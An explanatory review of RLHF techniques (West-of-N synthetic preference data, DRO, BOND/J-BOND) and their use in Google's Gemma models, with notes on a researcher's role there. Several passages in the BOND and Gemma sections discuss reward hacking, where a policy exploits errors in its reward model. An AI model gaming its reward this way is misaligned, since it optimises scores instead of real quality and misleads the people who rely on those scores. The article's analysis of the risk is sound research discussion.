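The team used three sets of preference data: TL;DR, which has summaries of Reddit posts; Anthropic HH, which has conversations rated for helpfulness or harmlessness; and UltraFeedback, which has a broad range of prompts. They used T5 with 11 billion parameters and, for UltraFeedback, Gemma 2B. In the main experiments, they trained the base model on half of the human comparisons so they could compare West-of-N with adding the other half.

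The clearest results come from a test on TL;DR that varied how the synthetic pairs were made. Accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with human raters on held-out pairs. Win rate is how often the reward model's pick from 64 responses beat a single response from the SFT model, according to a separate judge trained on held-out human comparisons.

| Training data | Accuracy, % | Best-of-64 win rate, % |
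|---|---|---|
| Half the human data | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| + plain self-training (two responses) | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| + best response and a random one | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| + best and worst (West-of-N) | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Plain self-training made the reward model slightly worse, which is consistent with the circularity argument. West-of-N raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the selected responses lost about a third less often. In the third row, oddly, accuracy fell while the win rate rose. Human test pairs are off-policy, so accuracy on them is an imperfect guide to how well a reward model picks among the policy's own responses.

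Some of the accuracy gain may come from ordinary distillation. The side-by-side base model already scored 72.5% on TL;DR, the same as the new reward model, and the team found larger gains with a side-by-side teacher than with one that scores single responses. Distillation would still be useful, because RLHF needs a model that scores single responses.

Overall, Pace and colleagues found that West-of-N helped about as much as adding a similar quantity of human data. It did better on TL;DR, where GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the West-of-N reward model to one whose reward model was trained on all the human comparisons. They attribute this to the extra human pairs improving accuracy mostly on responses the policy doesn't generate. West-of-N responses were orders of magnitude more likely under the SFT model than those in the human dataset, even at N = 64, where the selected responses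 are more unusual than at smaller N.

West-of-N also gave larger gains than two other ways of making synthetic pairs. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model compares two responses in place of a person. RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) prompts a model once for a good response and once for a bad one, and labels the first as better. West-of-N can start from RLAIF labels instead of human ones, and this fully synthetic combination did about as well as starting from human data.

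Both filters helped. Dropping low-confidence pairs improved accuracy more, while dropping unlikely responses gave better best-of-N selections. Earlier researchers at OpenAI had found that removing low-confidence pairs from human data made reward models worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the results differed because filtering shrank a limited human dataset, whereas synthetic pairs are easy to replace, and because human judgments of similar responses still carry information that a model's guesses lack.

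The procedure can be repeated, with each reward model labelling the data for the next. The gains in accuracy on human pairs shrank with repetition, but the responses the models selected kept improving.

West-of-N helped less when the base model was poor. Gains were smaller where the original labels were noisy, as in the helpfulness half of Anthropic HH and in pairs made with RLCD. This makes the method less useful in areas with little reliable human feedback, where it might seem most attractive.

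The team also expected that a large N might produce responses that the base model overrates, which should make results worse. They saw no decline up to N = 64, the largest value they tried. But their main judge was trained on the same kind of human comparisons as the base model, so it could share some of its errors. Their second judge, GPT-4, is a partial check on this.

### Later assessments

Later work has supported the idea that synthetic pairs should come from the policy, the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes synthetic preferences as the usual data for preference training and recommends drawing some of the responses from that model. It credits this finding to Tülu 3, a set of open models from late 2024. The labels and the choice of extreme pairs have been more contentious.

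In *RMBoost*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that training on noisy labels is equivalent to training on clean data with a weight on each example. A wrong label gets a very large weight because the weight's denominator includes the near-zero chance that a correct labeller would choose that label. RMBoost therefore chooses the label first. A language model writes one response and then a deliberately better or worse version of it, following instructions about qualities such as completeness or accuracy.

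The team, most of them at Google, ran West-of-N as a baseline. These are the accuracies of three small Google reward models on human-rated pairs:

| Reward model and dataset | Real data | + West-of-N | + RMBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1, question answering | 63.7 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| Gemini Nano-1, UltraFeedback | 79.7 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini Nano-1, TL;DR | 74.6 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemini Nano-2, question answering | 67.6 | 65.6 | 68.4 |
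| Gemini Nano-2, UltraFeedback | 93.0 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Gemini Nano-2, TL;DR | 80.5 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2-XXS, question answering | 70.3 | 67.2 | 75.0 |
| PaLM 2-XXS, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| PaLM 2-XXS, TL;DR | 71.5 | 71.1 | 72.7 |

West-of-N pairs lowered accuracy in six of the nine cases, while RMBoost pairs raised it in all nine. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that West-of-N improves any reward model. However, Shen and colleagues departed from the original method by generating the data with PaLM 2-L, a much larger model than the ones they were training, so the pairs lost the advantage of being on-policy. They also measured accuracy on human pairs, which Pace and colleagues considered less informative. But RMBoost also won a separate test in which each reward model picked the best of nine responses, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference.

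The noise argument applies better to RLAIF, which has to label whatever two responses it is given, than to West-of-N, which selects pairs that are easy to label. RMBoost's second response is a rewrite produced to instructions, so it may differ from anything the policy would write. Shen and colleagues accept this shift in exchange for cleaner labels.

Tao, Du and Li (2025) argue in *Limited Preference Data?* that generating text takes too much computation. Their method, LENS, takes the internal vectors that a language model computes for the responses in existing pairs, adds a little noise to a compressed version of them, and trains a small reward model on the resulting vectors. Expanding a set of 1,000 human pairs eightfold took 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.2 hours using generated text. On Anthropic's data, responses that the LENS reward model chose from 16 candidates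 scored 2.20 on a stronger reward model, compared with 1.93 for the best text-based method.

West-of-N also takes a lot of computation, since it discards 62 of every 64 responses it generates. Tao and colleagues also object that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, but West-of-N's tournament avoids this. They did not test West-of-N, so their results don't show that LENS is better. Because LENS makes small variations on existing responses, it probably does little for a dataset whose responses are already off-policy.

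The most direct analysis is by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. They asked what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from best-and-worst pairs if a perfect judge picks them. They first worked out a simplified case, where the best and the worst come from separate pools of N responses. With unlimited data, the learned score of a response is

log(probability of being the best of N / probability of being the worst of N),

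plus a constant for each prompt. This puts all responses in their true order, including the middling ones. When both come from the same pool, as in West-of-N, the result approaches this one exponentially fast as N grows. So training on extremes need not distort the ranking, which supports the basic design.

With limited data, a larger N helps by widening the gap between the scores the model should learn, so small errors are less likely to reverse their order. It also hurts by narrowing the range of comparisons. The best of 64 random responses is in the top 5% about 96% of the time, and the worst is in the bottom 5% just as often, so the model is almost never trained on a pair of average responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful.

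Their tests on UltraFeedback partly support this. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although the smaller N needed only half as many generated responses. With plenty of data, small values of N matched large ones but did not beat them. On artificial data, however, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points.

The fact that West-of-N's labels need no human annotation does not justify using a small N. Pukdee and colleagues assume a judge that never errs, but the judge in West-of-N is imperfect, and with such a judge N = 2 is the plain self-training that made the reward model worse. A large N also makes the labels more accurate, a benefit their analysis leaves out.

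They also found that a reward model for safety learned more when the pool contained extra low-scoring responses, which help to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. A well-trained policy seldom writes such responses, so sampling only from the policy may also leave gaps in the training data.

Pairing the best response with the worst seems less effective in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that such pairs stopped helping and often did harm. Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the average score worked better than rejecting the worst one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which a random rejected response did about as well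 as the worst one, whereas in the West-of-N test on TL;DR the random choice did clearly worse.

These findings don't contradict the West-of-N results, because a policy has to learn to write good responses, while a reward model only has to rank them. But they are a reason not to reuse West-of-N pairs unchanged for DPO. Xiao and colleagues had more success pairing the best of all the responses with the worst of only five.

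## RLHF algorithms and the current role at Google, 2024–2026

West-of-N and DPO both learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, but chatbot users usually see only one answer, which some of them rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (May 2024), Richemond, Tang and colleagues introduced Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which trains a policy on these single rated responses. They expect users to supply far more ratings than paid raters can supply comparisons. They also point out that comparisons get harder as models improve, because the rater has to choose between two good answers.

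Four of the 18 authors contributed equally: Pierre Richemond, Yunhao Tang, Rémi Munos and Bilal Piot. dblp lists Severyn 11th and Mallinson 12th, so neither appears to have led the work. Rafael Rafailov of Stanford, first author of the paper that introduced DPO, was also a coauthor.

### How DRO learns from one response

DRO has the same goal as RLHF, a high reward minus a KL penalty. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

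π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − V(x)) / τ).

Here r is the rating and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β did for West-of-N. V(x) is the value of the prompt, a number that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. It equals τ · log(average of exp(r/τ) over the SFT model's responses), so it is high for prompts that the SFT model already answers well.

Suppose a thumbs up counts as 1, a thumbs down as 0, τ is 1 and the prompt's value is 0.2. A response with a thumbs up should become e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely as under the SFT model, and one with a thumbs down e^−0.2, or about 0.8, times as likely. A value of 0.2 means that about 13% of the SFT model's responses would get a thumbs up, and the ideal policy raises this to 29%. On an easy prompt, where 90% of responses would get one, the value is 0.93 and a thumbs up raises a response's probability by only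 7%.

DPO can ignore V because it compares two responses to the same prompt, and V cancels out of the difference. With a single response nothing cancels, so DRO trains a second network to estimate V. Rearranging the formula gives the loss for both networks:

L = ½ · average of (r(x, y) − V(x) − τ · log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)))².

The loss is zero when the policy has changed the probability of every response by the right factor. If the policy in the first example has made the thumbs-up response only 1.5 times as likely so far, the logarithm is 0.4 instead of 0.8. Training then raises both the response's probability and the estimate of V.

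In DRO, an error in V makes the policy's update wrong, because the policy learns from responses it did not generate. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a similar term, called a baseline, from the reward to reduce noise. When a policy learns from its own responses, subtracting a baseline does not change the average update.

Richemond and colleagues prove that only the ideal policy and the correct value function V minimise the loss, provided that the data cover every response the SFT model could give. No real dataset comes close to this. If each prompt has just one response, the value network can memorise every rating, and the loss can fall to zero while the policy stays identical to the SFT model. In practice, DRO therefore relies on the value network to generalise from similar prompts.

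### How well DRO did

The team compared DRO with Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which also learns from single ratings. KTO borrows its loss from a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, and it simplifies the problem by treating all the prompts in a training batch as if they had the same value. The team trained T5 models of two sizes on UltraFeedback and had PaLM 2 judge the responses to 5,000 test prompts. These are the win rates:

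| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the SFT model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the SFT model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The value function accounts for some of DRO's lead. In a shorter training run with the smaller model, DRO beat the SFT model 76.6% of the time. Its win rate fell to 72.1% when the team used one value for a whole batch, and to 55.5% when the policy and the value function shared a network.

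The comparison with KTO was uneven because DRO had more information. DRO used UltraFeedback's numerical ratings in full, but KTO needs a yes or no, so it received only whether each rating was above the batch average. With real thumbs-up data, both methods would get one bit per response, but the team did not test that case. The team also tried three penalty strengths for KTO on the smaller model and reused the best one for the larger model without further tuning. The strongest of the three worked best, so a still stronger one might have done better.

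DRO's lead over KTO also shrank as the model grew, and two sizes are too few to tell whether it would disappear. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models. The evidence comes from one dataset, with a language model as judge and no ratings from real users, although the method was developed for such ratings.

### BOND and the best-of-N distribution

DRO is an offline method, so it trains on a fixed set of responses and never samples new ones from the policy. This saves a lot of computation but leaves the data off-policy, the problem that West-of-N addressed for reward models. Severyn's next paper, from July 2024, presented an online method, best-of-N distillation (BOND), in which the policy keeps generating responses during training and a reward model scores them.

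*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy so that a single sample would resemble the best of N samples from the SFT model, avoiding the extra computation of best-of-N sampling. Pier Giuseppe Sessa was the first author and Olivier Bachem the last. Severyn was 17th of 20, which again doesn't suggest that he led the work. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025.

The method needs to know how likely best-of-N is to return a given response. Let F be the share of the SFT model's responses to the prompt that score lower. For the response to win, one of the N samples must be that response and the other N − 1 must all score lower. If ties are rare enough to ignore,

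π_best-of-N(y) = π_SFT(y) · N · F^(N−1).

With N = 4, the response's probability changes by these factors:

| Rank among the SFT model's responses | Factor |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.004 |
| Median | 0.5 |
| 90th percentile | 2.9 |
| Best | 4 |

Best-of-4 sampling makes a response more likely if it ranks above about the 63rd percentile. It nearly eliminates bad responses, but makes even the very best one only four times as likely.

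Sessa and colleagues show that this is also what ordinary RLHF would produce if the reward were log F and the weight of the KL penalty were 1/(N − 1). N therefore controls how far the policy may move from the SFT model. The reward depends only on rank, so an absurdly high score for one response does no more harm than a score that narrowly puts it first. The logarithm also makes avoiding bad responses more important than finding excellent ones. Going from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward by 3.9, while going from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7.

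Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two features make BOND more resistant to reward hacking. This is plausible when the reward model's scores are exaggerated, but using ranks doesn't help when the model scores a bad response above a good one.

### Matching the distribution

Training requires a measure of how far the policy is from its target distribution. KL divergence can be computed in either direction, and each penalises different mistakes. The forward divergence averages over the responses that best-of-N returns, so it is large when the policy gives some of them too little probability. The backward divergence averages over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy produces responses that best-of-N would almost never return.

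Suppose best-of-N returns two good answers equally often. A policy that gives one of them 99% of the time and the other 1% has a forward divergence of 1.6 and a backward divergence of 0.6. Another policy gives each good answer 40% of the time, and 20% of the time gives a bad answer that best-of-N returns once in a thousand cases. Its forward divergence is 0.2 and its backward divergence is 0.9.

BOND uses a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence, usually with equal weights. The forward part amounts to fine-tuning on the winning responses, and the backward part is reinforcement learning with the rank-based reward. In a test on summarising news articles with N = 8, equal weights brought the policy close to best-of-N by both measures. Training on the forward part alone improved the summaries' scores much less.

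Training with a large N would still take a lot of compute. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating a step with a small N. The best of two samples from a best-of-2 policy is the best of four from the original, so six rounds of best-of-2 correspond to best-of-64. Each round samples from a reference model called the anchor, which starts as the SFT model and follows the policy as it improves.

The practical version, J-BOND, works like this for each prompt:

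1. Sample one response from the policy and two from the anchor, and score all three with the reward model.
2. Train the policy to imitate the better of the two anchor responses.
3. If the policy's own response scored below both anchor responses, give it a reward of −log 16, or about −2.8. Otherwise, give it zero.
4. Apply a KL penalty to keep the policy near the anchor.
5. Move the anchor's weights a small part of the way, for instance 2%, towards the policy's.

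The −log 16 in step 3 makes the crude reward correct on average for a median response. Such a response scores below both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its average reward is a quarter of −log 16, or −log 2, which is exactly the ideal value, log F. The approximation is also good at the 10th percentile, where the average is −2.2 and the ideal is −2.3. It is poor for the very worst responses: at the 1st percentile the average is −2.7 and the ideal is −4.6, so J-BOND penalizes them less than true best-of-N would.

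### Results on Gemma

Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's family of models with downloadable weights. They compared it with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run at four strengths of the KL penalty. On the 7-billion-parameter model, J-BOND gained more reward than any of the four REINFORCE versions for a given distance from the SFT model. Moving the anchor a little at every step gained the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, but kept the trained model closer to the SFT model.

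"BOND: Aligning LLMs with Best-of-N Distillation" presents J-BOND's lack of a preset penalty strength as an advantage. But because the anchor keeps moving, the policy drifts steadily away from the SFT model for as long as training continues, so someone still has to choose how fast the anchor moves and when to stop. The curves plot the score from the same reward model that trained the policy, so they can't show whether the policy has learned to exploit that model's mistakes. Distance from the SFT model is at best an indirect sign of such exploitation.

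Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 model families. Sessa and colleagues note that the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 beat a similar model from Mistral on safety and instruction following. The two models differ in much more than their RLHF algorithm, so the result is weak evidence for BOND.

Other researchers had the same idea at about the same time. Sessa and colleagues say that a method by Afra Amini and others has the same formulation as BOND, except that it uses only the backward divergence and has no moving anchor. A group led by Lin Gui combined fine-tuning on the best response with DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses. The BOND paper doesn't test BOND directly against either method, so its evidence for the Jeffreys divergence and the anchor comes from comparisons between versions of BOND.

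Google has kept using the approach. For *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma team used an RLHF algorithm similar to Gemma 1.1's, with a reward model about ten times as large as the policy. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage based on improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several policies. Rewards no longer came only from human preferences, as the team also rewarded code that ran correctly and mathematical answers that matched a known solution, which leaves less room for reward hacking.

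The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. In June 2026, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 1451 in blind comparisons by human raters on the Arena website, compared with 1366 for the largest Gemma 3. Pre-training, architecture and data changed too, so none of this gain can be attributed to BOND in particular.

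### Position at Google

West-of-N (January 2024) and DRO (May 2024) list Severyn under Google Research, while BOND (July 2024) lists Google DeepMind. Severyn may have moved between the two, or BOND, which gives the same affiliation for all 20 authors, may simply name the group that led the paper.

The most specific account of Severyn's recent work comes from The Org, the directory that lists Severyn as research director and principal scientist. Its undated profile credits Severyn with leading post-training for the free version of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and with being "core model quality lead" for Gemini and its predecessor, the chatbot Bard. It also mentions earlier work on language generation for Google Assistant, which would fit the text-editing papers on shortening voice answers. Severyn's page on Google's research website lists only publications, so the title and leadership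 roles remain unconfirmed by Google or Severyn.

Severyn's contributions to Gemma are better documented. Severyn is not on the contributor list in *Gemma* (2024), the March 2024 report on the first models, but is on the list for Gemma 2, from that summer, along with Krause. The July 2026 report on Gemma 4, the most recent first-hand record of this work, also lists Severyn, as well as Malmi, Adamek, Daniil Mirylenka and Arthur Bražinskas, all coauthors from the text-editing and small-model papers. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 reports list core contributors separately, and Severyn is not among them in either. The lists don't give individual tasks, so they don't show whether Severyn worked on post-training, data or something else.

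Léonard Hussenot, the third author of BOND, leads the Gemma post-training team. This doesn't conflict with The Org's profile, which concerns the free version of Gemini, not Gemma. On a personal website, Hussenot also mentions contributing to the post-training of many versions of Bard and Gemini. People from the BOND team therefore worked on Gemini as well, which makes the profile's claims more plausible but doesn't confirm them.

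Severyn now publishes research papers less often. As of February 2026, dblp listed nothing newer than the conference version of BOND. But dblp omits the Gemma 2 report, so it does not fully cover work done in large product teams.

### Public statements

No interview, talk or essay in which Severyn discusses AI risk appears to be public. The nearest thing is in jointly written work such as BOND, a paper Severyn wrote with 19 co-authors. It ends with the hope that the work will help to align AI systems, "making them safer and more reliable". The paper also relates BOND to iterated amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. In that proposal, a person working with several copies of a model gives better answers than the model alone, a new model learns to imitate those answers, and the cycle repeats.

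BOND uses the same loop of improvement and imitation, but improves by picking the response that a fixed reward model scores highest. This raises the policy's scores from that reward model but does not help people judge harder tasks. The paper makes the comparison briefly in its discussion of related work and does not indicate which of its authors hold a view on the larger proposal.
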